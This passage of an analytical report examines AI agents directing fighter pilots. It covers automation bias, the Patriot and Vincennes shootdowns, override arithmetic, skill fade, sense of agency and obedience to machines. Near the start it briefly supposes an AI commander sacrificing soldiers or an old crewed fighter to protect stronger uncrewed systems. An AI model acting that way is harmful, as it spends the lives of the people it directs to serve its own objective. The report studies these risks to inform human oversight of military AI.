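Still, a machine can have authority over a task without anyone thinking it more valuable than the people it directs. An airline captain who follows a TCAS instruction to climb does not lose status. The objection is much stronger when a machine weighs people against equipment. Sparrow and Henschke imagine an AI general using soldiers as cannon fodder to clear the way for a powerful uncrewed system. In the air, an agent whose only goal was to preserve the strongest force might send an old crewed fighter into danger ahead of a new drone.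 A rule that it may never trade a pilot for a drone would remove the worst of the problem.

Sparrow and Henschke also challenge people who make these objections to explain how it can be right for a machine to kill people if it is wrong for one to tell them what to do. One possible answer is that an air force owes its own pilots care that it does not owe enemy combatants, so someone could accept autonomous weapons and still reject machine command. In the end, Sparrow and Henschke do not resolve the clash between Kantian intuitions and concern for consequences, and they doubt that people responsible for winning wars should resist minotaurs.

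Some arguments from consequences count against machine direction. Henschke suggested in the 2024 conversation that civilians would deeply distrust an invading force if they believed an AI was making its decisions, even if the force obeyed every law of war. He offered no survey data, but an air force that depends on public support would have to treat that distrust as a military disadvantage.

### Where Scharre and Sparrow still differ

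By the 2023 debate, Scharre had given up the chess example. He said chess programs were now so good that the human "just gets in the way". He reported that Kasparov now preferred to compare the human to a shepherd, who picks the right program for each job and lets it work.

Scharre had therefore come to base his case for human control more on ethics than on performance. He asked whether there are tasks that only humans should do, even when machines can do them. His main candidate was the decision to use force, which he called the essence of the military profession. Unlike the argument from chess, this one could hold even if an AI agent beat every pilot.

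Sparrow agrees that some decisions must stay with people, and the one he insists on is the decision to start a war. He is much less confident that a military can keep such a limit during a battle, because an enemy that ignores it may win. Scharre thinks governments have more choice than Sparrow suggests. He pointed out that China and the United States use facial recognition very differently, and that the Pentagon was then spending only about 1 percent of its budget on AI. The US Air Force has since ordered AI-flown jets in quantity, so slow adoption is no longer much of a safeguard. But the Air Force has also promised that only a human will decide to release the jets' weapons, which is the kind of choice Scharre had in mind.

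Scharre also asked Sparrow whether minotaur warfare was something to pursue or to run away from. Sparrow did not choose. He said that in any given battle it would be hard not to hand over to the better machine, but that the point of victory is for human beings to lead their own lives. Later he asked, more practically, why anyone would enlist to be "fodder for the machines".

Other writers have since questioned whether two images are enough. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can control military AI in various ways and that useful policy needs a careful classification of these ways. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026), about organisations in general, keeps the minotaur image but applies it to teams in which the AI drives the decisions and the humans may still hold a formal override. It warns that leaders in such teams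 may believe their oversight is strong when it is not. The same would apply to a pilot who is allowed to refuse any shot but never does.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares the human to a dog handler, as Search did after overriding the YFQ-42A. The dog acts on its own, but the handler remains responsible for what it does. Wood also separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its morals. A weapon might find and hit enemy vehicles every time without ever checking for civilians nearby. Likewise, an agent's record of winning every practice fight justifies trust only in its performance. A commander deciding whether her pilots should fire on its cues also needs to know how often it holds back when it should.

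## What following a machine does to a pilot's judgement

A pilot's authority to refuse a machine's cues protects other people only if he refuses the right ones. Automation bias may lead him to trust a bad cue and fire at an airliner. Algorithm aversion may lead him to reject a correct cue and hold fire while the enemy it marked shoots at his wingman.

Automation bias produces errors of commission, such as firing at a friendly aircraft because the AI co-pilot cued the shot. It also produces errors of omission, such as never looking for a second group of enemy aircraft because the co-pilot missed it. Omissions are harder to prevent because nothing prompts the pilot to check.

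A more accurate machine makes automation bias more likely. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose, for example, that checking a cue takes a pilot 9 seconds and the agent is right 99 times in 100. If he checks 100 cues, he spends 15 minutes finding one mistake, and the other 99 checks only delay correct shots. He soon comes to see checking as a waste of time. If the agent were wrong one time in five, he would find a mistake for every 45 seconds of checking and would probably keep looking.

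A pilot following a machine may still check his instruments, but people sometimes explain away a reading that contradicts the machine, or look straight at it without taking it in.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the jet began its descent. The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying directly at the battery. The Patriot crew sent the electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

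The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but the training had not focused on false alarms or on the specific weapons Iraq had. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

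A more sceptical battery crew would still have had little to check the computer against. The Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The programmers had based the definition of an anti-radiation missile on weapons from all over the world, making it broad enough to include a descending jet.

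On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18C returning to its aircraft carrier, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both losses and described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of war the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

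Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles, many of the alarms raised by even very accurate software would be false. Suppose, with an invented error rate, that the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile and never missed a real one. Over the whole war it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false even though it judged 99.99 percent of friendly sorties correctly. A crew that knew only the 99.99 percent figure would trust an alarm far too much.

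Neither inquiry used the term "automation bias", which only partly fits the crews. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation of the Tornado's loss concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between an operator who trusts a machine too much and a military whose procedures require him to. The Patriot crews mostly fit the second case, as would a pilot whose squadron had ordered him to fire on every cue. Telling him to be more sceptical would achieve little while the order stood. The Defense Science Board accordingly recommended changing the Patriot's software and displays, as well as its training, to give operators more control.

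### The USS Vincennes

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is often cited as an example of the opposite error. Kahn and colleagues write that the Aegis air defence system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry does not support that account. In an endorsement attached to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was a job for people.

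Aegis held data that should have helped the captain and his crew. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing continuously and transmitting only a kind of transponder code that any aircraft can use. But the crew told the captain that it was descending and had transmitted a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used. An operator selected the airliner's track on his console and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the small area from which his equipment received codes stayed near the airfield, so it could pick up a code from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and the airliner kept that label.

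Another crew member then began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had become convinced an attack was under way and unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him. He testified that he had worked with these people and "had no reason to doubt them". The captain, who was also fighting a group of small boats, decided to fire on the aircraft less than four minutes after he first learned of it. The captain of a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, noted the aircraft's altitude as 11,000 feet and judged it no threat.

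The Vincennes crew misread one piece of equipment, neglected better data from another, and believed each other. The case is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew did not distrust their machine, but it had the same result. Correct information from a machine failed to change a human decision. The investigators thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

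Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, given how little time the captain had and how many other signs seemed to point to an attack. The investigators and Crowe wanted changes to the ship's large screens, which could not show altitude as it changed. An AI co-pilot could have the same fault. If its sensors detect a contact climbing like an airliner but the display shows only a hostile symbol, the pilot cannot use that evidence to overrule the cue.

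### Experiments with imperfect aids

An experiment can compare people who have an automated aid with people who do not, whereas an inquiry cannot rerun a shootdown without the machine. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published such an experiment. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the ordinary instruments were always correct and in view.

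The volunteers without the aid did better at the monitoring task. Those with it missed events it did not point out, and sometimes followed its recommendations even though their training and the instruments contradicted it. They could have avoided all of these errors by reading the instruments. However, the volunteers were students, and professional pilots have much more practice at reading instruments.

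*Automation*, a report on a related experiment, compared people with and without an aid on the same events and found that the aid modestly improved performance on all those where it made no error. The value of such an aid therefore depends partly on how often it fails.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in flight scenarios that allowed both omission and commission errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But when the experimenters imposed accountability on some pilots, it had no significant effect. The researchers found the link with pilots' own feelings only in a later analysis, so it may be that careful people are more inclined to feel accountable. An air force that threatens to punish pilots for accepting bad cues should not expect the threat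 alone to make them check.

The pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had never appeared. Similarly, after the Vincennes fired, one of its crew recalled that the airliner had been at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away, but the recordings show it at that height only as it fell after the missile hit. A pilot asked why he accepted a cue may therefore honestly describe evidence he never saw, so investigators also need a recording of his display.

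### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in a nine-country survey in 2022. To match the cadets, they used only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the features partly or fully hidden. They gave a first answer and then usually received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and they could keep their answer or change it.

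On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI less than half as often as the public did. They made this error in 3.9 percent of their AI trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592) for the public. Those totals include trials in which the AI was right and the error was impossible. For trials with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

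Skill at the task may partly explain the difference. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI at about the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These figures probably greatly overstate algorithm aversion. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 AI trials. The reported total is 516, close to that number, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. Cadets who kept a correct first answer would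 then count as averse to the algorithm.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may have protected the cadets, but they did not test that explanation. The cadets were not pilots, and they took the survey for a small amount of course credit, with no lives at stake. Most importantly, the AI was wrong about half the time. No air force would knowingly put such an agent in a fighter, and automation bias is most likely when an agent is nearly always right. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something the AI had missed.

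### When an override helps

Even a pilot who catches many of the machine's errors can make the team less accurate, because he will also reject some correct calls. Three numbers determine the result. Let p be the share of the machine's calls that are correct, h the share of its errors that the pilot corrects, and f the share of its correct calls that he wrongly rejects. If each call has only two possible answers, such as hostile or not hostile, then:

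team accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

The team's accuracy is the share of calls that the machine gets right and the pilot leaves alone, plus the share that the machine gets wrong and he corrects. Suppose he corrects half of the machine's errors (h = 0.5) and wrongly rejects 5 percent of its correct calls (f = 0.05). If the machine is 80 percent accurate, the team's accuracy is 0.76 + 0.10, or 86 percent, so his overrides add 6 percentage points. If the machine is 95 percent accurate, the team's accuracy is 0.9025 + 0.025, or 92.75 percent, so his overrides reduce accuracy by 2.25 points.

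When a machine is accurate, a pilot has few errors to correct and many correct calls he might wrongly reject. If it makes 50 errors in 1,000 calls, and he corrects half of them but rejects 5 percent of its correct calls, he fixes 25 errors and adds 47 or 48. His overrides improve accuracy only if (1 − p)h is greater than pf, where p is the machine's accuracy, h is the share of its errors he corrects and f is the share of its correct calls he rejects. At these values of h and f, his overrides lower accuracy once the machine is more than about 91 percent accurate.

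Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, though, and shooting down an airliner is much worse than losing a shot. Suppose an uncorrected machine error counts as 10 points of harm and a wrong rejection as 1. Without an override, the 95 percent accurate machine's 50 errors add up to 500 points. With it, the 25 remaining errors add up to 250 and the wrong rejections to 47.5, for a total of 297.5. The override reduces harm even though it makes the team less accurate, and it would continue to do so until the machine was about 99 percent accurate.

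The benefit depends heavily on the pilot. The table uses invented values to compare the cost, with the same machine, for pilots who lean towards one error or the other.

| Pilot | Machine errors he corrects | Correct calls he rejects | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no override | None | None | 500 |
| Checks carefully | 50% | 5% | 297.5 |
| Trusts the machine too much | 10% | 1% | 459.5 |
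| Trusts the machine too little | 50% | 30% | 535 |

Automation bias removes most of the benefit of the override. Algorithm aversion, if it is strong enough, makes the override worse than useless.

A wrong rejection can also do more harm than an uncorrected error. If the agent proposes a turn to escape a missile, wrongly rejecting it may lose the aircraft, while an unnecessary turn uses some fuel and loses some speed. If a wrong rejection counts as 10 points of harm and an uncorrected error as 1, the careful pilot raises the total from 200 points per 1,000 calls to 500, even with an agent that is only 80 percent accurate. This is a further reason to let an agent dodge without permission but require permission to fire.

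In the formula, the pilot's behaviour is fixed, but he may check less when the machine improves. Suppose an upgrade raises the agent's accuracy from 95 to 99 percent, and he then corrects only 10 percent of its errors instead of half. The upgrade is still worth having, because the number of errors that get past him in 1,000 calls falls from 25 to 9, but the number he catches also falls, from 25 to one.

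### Skills that fade

A pilot's ability to catch the agent's errors may also decline over the years, as the agent does more of the work that once kept him in practice. The best evidence on lost skills comes from airline pilots. Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a simulator, switching off the automation in stages. With the autopilot off, the pilots flew by hand but followed the flight director's computed steering instructions. With the flight director off as well, they worked out the steering from their instruments. With everything off, they also had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

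*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying held up well, even among those who said they seldom practised. Their cognitive skills had weakened, including the ability to follow the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating that mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work" and that the more worrying problems appeared there.

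*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand-flying. In its test, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand without help from the automation. How accurately they stayed on the approach path differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice and training. The study compared short-haul with long-haul crews and captains with first officers, who may differ in other ways too, so it cannot show how far any one pilot's skill had fallen. But its sample was almost eight times the size of Casner's, and its results make it risky to assume that pilots keep their hand-flying skills without practice.

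In the first stage of Casner's test, pilots flew by hand on a computer's instructions, much as a pilot would under an agent's direction. That pilot might still handle the aircraft well but lose the habit of working out where the enemy is, which target matters most and when to leave. He needs those skills to recognise a bad cue. If the share of errors he corrected fell from 50 to 30 percent, he would leave 35 errors uncorrected in every 1,000 calls from a 95 percent accurate agent, instead of 25. Squadron leaders might not notice, because he would still fly well and the agent would still be right nearly every time.

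The airline studies cannot show how quickly pilots' judgement would decline in a fighter squadron. Airline crews navigate along planned routes, while fighter pilots have to judge an opponent who is trying to deceive them. Fighter pilots also train for combat far more often than airline pilots practise flying without automation, which should slow the decline if some of that training takes place without the agent.

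### Training, displays and trust

Training can reduce one kind of automation bias. In a simulated flight study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who had first been taught about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer errors of commission (following a wrong instruction from the machine) than people given other instructions, but just as many errors of omission (missing something the machine didn't report). That makes sense, because someone who has learned to question the machine's instructions has nothing to question when it is silent. A pilot might do better with a fixed routine, such as searching part of the sky himself at set intervals whether or not the agent has reported anything there.

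They also found that crews of two missed events and followed wrong instructions just as often as people working alone. Putting a weapon systems officer behind the pilot would therefore not automatically add a second check, since each might assume that the machine or the other person had already looked.

An air force could go beyond warnings and train pilots in a simulator with an agent that sometimes gives faulty advice. As in a flight test with false cues, instructors would have to count the good cues a pilot rejected as well as the bad ones he caught. Suppose the training raised the share of bad cues the careful pilot caught from 50 to 60 percent, but also raised the share of good cues he rejected from 5 to 12 percent. With the weights used for the table, his total harm would rise from 297.5 to 314 even though he caught more mistakes. For at least part of the course, faulty cues would also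 have to be about as rare as they are in real flying, because a pilot who expects one cue in three to be bad gets no practice at staying alert when nearly all of them are good.

Another remedy is to show how confident the agent is in each cue. If the confidence figures are right, the pilot can spend his time on the doubtful ones. Suppose the 95 percent accurate agent marks 800 of its 1,000 calls as confident, of which 8 are wrong, and the other 200 as doubtful, of which 42 are wrong. If the careful pilot checks only the doubtful calls, he does one-fifth of the work, and the total loss is 297.9 points, almost exactly what it was when he checked them all.

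The cadets in the West Point study did respond to information of this kind. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. The public hardly responded. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, meaning that it matched the adviser's reliability. But the two advisers were wrong equally often, which the cadets had no way of knowing. The result therefore shows that the cadets took the claim about testing seriously, and they would have responded to a false claim too.

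Confidence figures are most likely to mislead in conditions the designers did not foresee. The Tornado met all of the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a display based on those criteria would presumably have shown high confidence. Explanations can also mislead. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations could increase misplaced trust, while the best designs made people question the machine's output and verify it independently. This is a reason to show a fighter pilot a contact's altitude, speed and transponder code rather than a sentence about why the agent classified it as hostile.

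Practice without the agent is the most direct remedy for lost skill. Casner's group suggested that how well pilots retain the cognitive skills may depend on how actively they stay engaged while the automation is flying. A squadron could switch the agent off for some training flights. On others, it could have the pilot choose a target before he sees the agent's choice, as the cadets answered before getting the advice. That would keep him thinking and show how often he and the agent disagree. Choosing first would take seconds that he may not have in combat, so it suits training better than war.

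DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme has also tried to gauge pilots' trust in flight, using cockpit sensors that record their physical responses. These measurements could reveal unease that a pilot does not want to admit. But a pilot may be relaxed because the agent is flying well or because he has stopped paying attention. False cues, such as one that points at a friendly jet, would help to distinguish the two. A pilot who is as calm about that cue as he is about the others trusts the agent too much.

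## What following a machine does to morale and the sense of responsibility

Measuring a pilot's trust in an agent does not show whether he thinks of the shots as his own or wants to keep doing the job. Nobody appears to have published a study that follows fighter pilots under AI direction and asks them about either. Centaur's three flights took place within a week, and the crews who rode with agents in the X-62A have described individual flights rather than months of service.

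The closest flight evidence is a Canadian study, *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which examined how trust forms, lasts or fades when people work with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. But it looked at routine autonomous flights, and trust is only one part of morale, since a pilot could trust an agent completely and still hate working for it.

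All the other evidence is further from the case. The table ranks it, with the closest first.

| Evidence | People | Task | Source of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optionally piloted aircraft | Flight-test teams | Real flying | People, while software flew |
| Drone crews | Military aircrew | Remote flying | People |
| Surveys about military AI | Officers and cadets | Imagined wars | An imagined AI partner |
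| Experiments on orders | Cadets and privates | Giving electric shocks | People |
| Aircraft automation experiment | Aerospace laboratory staff | A simple simulation | A computer |
| Work run by algorithm | Drivers and warehouse workers | Their daily jobs | Software |
| Robot and AI supervisors | Civilian volunteers | Short experiments | A robot or an AI |

This order gives the most weight to who the people were, because pilots choose their profession and train for years to enter it. A reader who cared most about the experience of taking instructions from software would put the drivers and warehouse workers first.

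Researchers can now practically test how following a machine affects pilots' morale, at least in a simulator. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj and Schneider, 2025) describes a link that brings trained AI fighter agents into VR-Forces, a widely used military simulation program, where people can fly with or against them. Researchers could have pilots take cues from an agent or a human officer for several weeks, and then ask how they feel about the work.

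### Feeling like the author of a shot

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. Asking people about it directly is unreliable because they tend to overrate their own influence and take credit for good results, so psychologists often use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people press a key and hear a tone soon afterwards, they usually judge the gap to be shorter than when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes their finger move. If the real gap is 500 milliseconds, someone might say 400 after a voluntary press and 520 after a forced one. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

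Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied this measure to an aircraft task. Their 13 participants worked at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA but had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. Each watched a simulated aircraft follow its planned path until another aircraft got in the way. Resolving the conflict meant choosing a new heading, dialling it in and pressing a button to engage it. A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later, reporting whether the conflict was over, and the participant estimated the delay.

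At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, dialled it in and pressed the button. At the next level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, it also dialled the heading in, leaving the participant only the button press, and at the highest it did everything while the participant watched. With each increase in automation, the estimated delay grew and participants gave lower ratings of how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

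The three levels at which the participant pressed the button offer the most useful comparison for a fighter pilot. The press was the same each time, but it felt less like the participant's own act when the computer had done more of the work beforehand. The Gripen pilot who fired on Centaur's signal was in a similar position, because the agent had planned the attack and pointed the jet. The shot would probably have felt more like his own act if he had set it up himself.

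The participants had never flown a plane, so they had no flying skill for a computer to take over. Experienced pilots might react more strongly to automation, or might be so used to it that they hardly react at all. Automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay. The longest delay was 2.25 seconds, but a missile fired beyond visual range may take far longer to reach its target. Berberian and colleagues also left it to later research to find out whether people who feel more in control perform better.

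People's sense of control also varies with how reliable the system is, according to *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* connects the sense of agency with feelings of responsibility and regret, and notes a proposal that losing this sense is one reason operators struggle to take over when automation fails. If that is right, a pilot's detachment from the agent's decisions could harm safety as well as morale.

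### What orders do to soldiers' sense of agency

Pilots are already used to taking orders, which might make a machine's instructions easier to accept. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) studied how people in the Belgian military experience their actions under orders. Participants worked in pairs. One could press a key to give the other a painful electric shock for a little money, or press a second key that gave no shock. In some trials the participant with the keys chose freely, and in others an experimenter said which key to press. A tone followed every press, and the same participant estimated the delay between the two. The pair then swapped roles, so both knew what the shocks felt like.

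The first study compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students, all men. The students judged the delay to be shorter when they chose freely than when they followed orders, as expected if orders weaken the sense of agency. The cadets' estimates hardly differed between the two conditions. The source of the orders, an army captain in uniform or a civilian scientist, made no difference, but both were human.

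The second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates. Only the senior cadets showed the same pattern as the civilians. Caspar and colleagues suggest that serving as a subordinate weakens people's sense of agency even when they choose freely, and that training officers to answer for their actions may restore it.

Their measure makes the first part of that explanation hard to confirm. To compare people who use numbers differently, they subtracted each participant's average estimate from his individual estimates. If one cadet always estimated 400 milliseconds and another always estimated 500, both would score zero in both conditions, even though the first may have felt more in control throughout. The scores are good evidence of how much orders changed each person's experience, but weaker evidence of how much agency he felt overall.

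The groups also consisted of different people, each tested once, so training may not explain the differences between them. Senior cadets had master's degrees, for example, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate. Clothing is a less likely explanation, because *Does the cowl make the monk?* reports that people who chose freely had a stronger sense of agency in a military uniform than in their own clothes. The soldiers' uniforms should therefore have raised their scores.

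Fighter pilots in most air forces are officers, so the senior cadets are the best match. Despite their training, they felt less agency when they followed orders than when they chose for themselves. A pilot used to choosing his own shots may therefore notice the loss of agency more than a private would. But the senior cadets' brains still responded strongly to the tone after an ordered key press, which Caspar and colleagues interpret as a sign that the cadets were still attending to the results of their actions.

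Refusing a machine's cue may not fully restore a pilot's sense of agency either. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did it to help somebody. A pilot who declines a targeting cue because the target could be an airliner might feel uneasy about refusing as well as about the cue.

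The commander may feel less responsible too. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they gave orders than when they acted themselves, and the people who received the orders also felt less agency. If a squadron commander orders her pilots to follow an agent, she may think of a shot as the pilot's act, and the pilot may think of it as hers or the agent's. The same article reports that people feel more agency when they have more actions to choose from. Offering the pilot two suitable targets instead of one might therefore help, if he has time to compare them.

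A pilot with a weaker sense of agency may still feel just as guilty after a mistake. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander does, because he was the one driving. A pilot who shot down an airliner on an agent's cue might feel the same way, even if he believed the agent had made the decision. Yet he might take little pride in a successful shot.

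### Whether people obey machines

People may feel differently about a machine's orders and still obey them. Four online experiments with a total of 1,701 participants compared obedience to human and AI supervisors. In the first three, participants played a personnel officer at a company that needed to cut salaries, and proposed a cut for a single parent earning $38,500. A supervisor who controlled the officer's pay and promotion then told them to make the cut $4,151, saying that single parents take more days off. Participants could change their proposal or keep it.

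The researchers measured how far each person moved from the first proposal towards the supervisor's figure. Someone who moved from $1,000 to $2,000 would score about 0.32. In the first experiment, the average was 0.31 under a human supervisor and 0.24 under an AI. In the fourth, where participants believed they were setting a real bonus for another person, the averages were 0.40 and 0.29.

People may have obeyed the AI less because they did not believe it could think and feel as a human does, but the evidence is mixed. Participants obeyed a human described as lacking empathy and foresight about as little as they obeyed the AI. But describing the AI as powerful and capable of emotion did not make them obey it more. In the first experiment, the gap between obedience to the human and obedience to the AI was larger among people who said they usually obeyed their leaders without argument, so a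 military habit of obeying officers may not transfer to software.

A laboratory experiment in Poland found no such difference. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) adapted Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the volunteers did not know were fake. Twenty people took their instructions from a professor and 20 from a humanoid robot. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 people in each group pressed all ten shock buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot stopped at button 8.

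Groups of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate difference, and some of the same researchers found one when they studied boring work. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), 63 percent of participants obeyed a robot and 75 percent obeyed a human. Those under the robot also worked more slowly and less effectively. A pilot might likewise follow every cue from an AI co-pilot, but a little later and with less effort than if it came from a flight lead.

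Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. The salary experiments could detect a small loss of obedience because participants could move any part of the way towards the figure they were given. In the shock experiment, the outcome was mostly all-or-nothing, and nearly everyone continued to the end. The shocks also rose in steps, so each was only slightly stronger than the last. The supervisor in the salary experiments asked for the whole cut at once and gave an openly discriminatory reason.

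The volunteers in the shock experiment may have been obeying the university as well as the robot. Scientists had invited them to a laboratory and put the robot in charge, so they could reasonably assume that responsible people had approved its instructions. A squadron commander who orders her pilots to follow an agent lends it her authority in the same way. On this evidence, her pilots would probably obey it most of the time, including sometimes when they should refuse.

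### Handing the schedule to a robot

Some people prefer to let a machine decide. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues recruited 24 people around a university campus for a small manufacturing job. Each worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch and assemble eight Lego kits. Every participant tried three arrangements. In one, the participant assigned all the work. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything.

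Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks. The team was also fastest that way. The robot assigned and ordered the tasks in 30 seconds, compared with more than five minutes on average when the participant assigned them, and assembly was about a minute quicker. One participant said planning for three workers was a headache. Another, who preferred to keep control, thought there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

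The preference was much weaker in a second experiment, where a human took the robot's place, even though the same software secretly produced the schedules. Participants felt that the human liked and appreciated them more than the robot did. But the same authority improved their opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human. The robot may have appealed to them partly because they were surprised that it could plan.

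Participants who let the robot do the scheduling gave up a chore they had done for a few minutes with pen and paper. A fighter pilot might be just as glad to give up sorting radar returns, but choosing when to attack is a skill he has spent years learning and is probably proud of. Some participants suggested a compromise in which the robot assigns the work but people can override it when they are bored or overwhelmed.

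Each trial also lasted only about 15 minutes, and the robot could not punish anyone. Workers managed by algorithms face both long hours and penalties. In 2019, journalists published documents from a labour dispute showing that an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 workers for low productivity in roughly a year. Software tracked each worker's output and generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, although supervisors could override them.

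Uber and Lyft drivers described a similar mixture of convenience and resentment in interviews for a 2015 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues. They generally accepted the passengers the app assigned them, but some switched it off to avoid trips they did not want. Some also resented being held responsible in their ratings for things they could not control, such as traffic.

Machines improve some of these jobs. Gombolay and colleagues cite a CNN report that robots made warehouse work more pleasant by bringing the shelves to the workers, which saved them long walks to collect goods. Low pay and insecure contracts cause some of the discontent among drivers and warehouse workers, and pilots are less affected by both. The closest parallel for pilots would be a performance report that counted the cues they refused.

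### What officers and cadets think of military AI

Surveys of military attitudes can confuse trust, support and willingness to serve. Trust is the expectation that a system will work as promised, support is the view that the armed forces should adopt it, and willingness to serve is a person's readiness to take or keep a job working with it. An officer who distrusts an AI agent may still support buying it because the enemy has one. A pilot may trust the same agent but resign because it has taken over the part of the job he enjoyed.

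*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare selected officers for senior posts. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a war against a powerful enemy and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the system's accuracy, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians it was likely to kill. This design shows which features change people's answers, even if they could not name those features.

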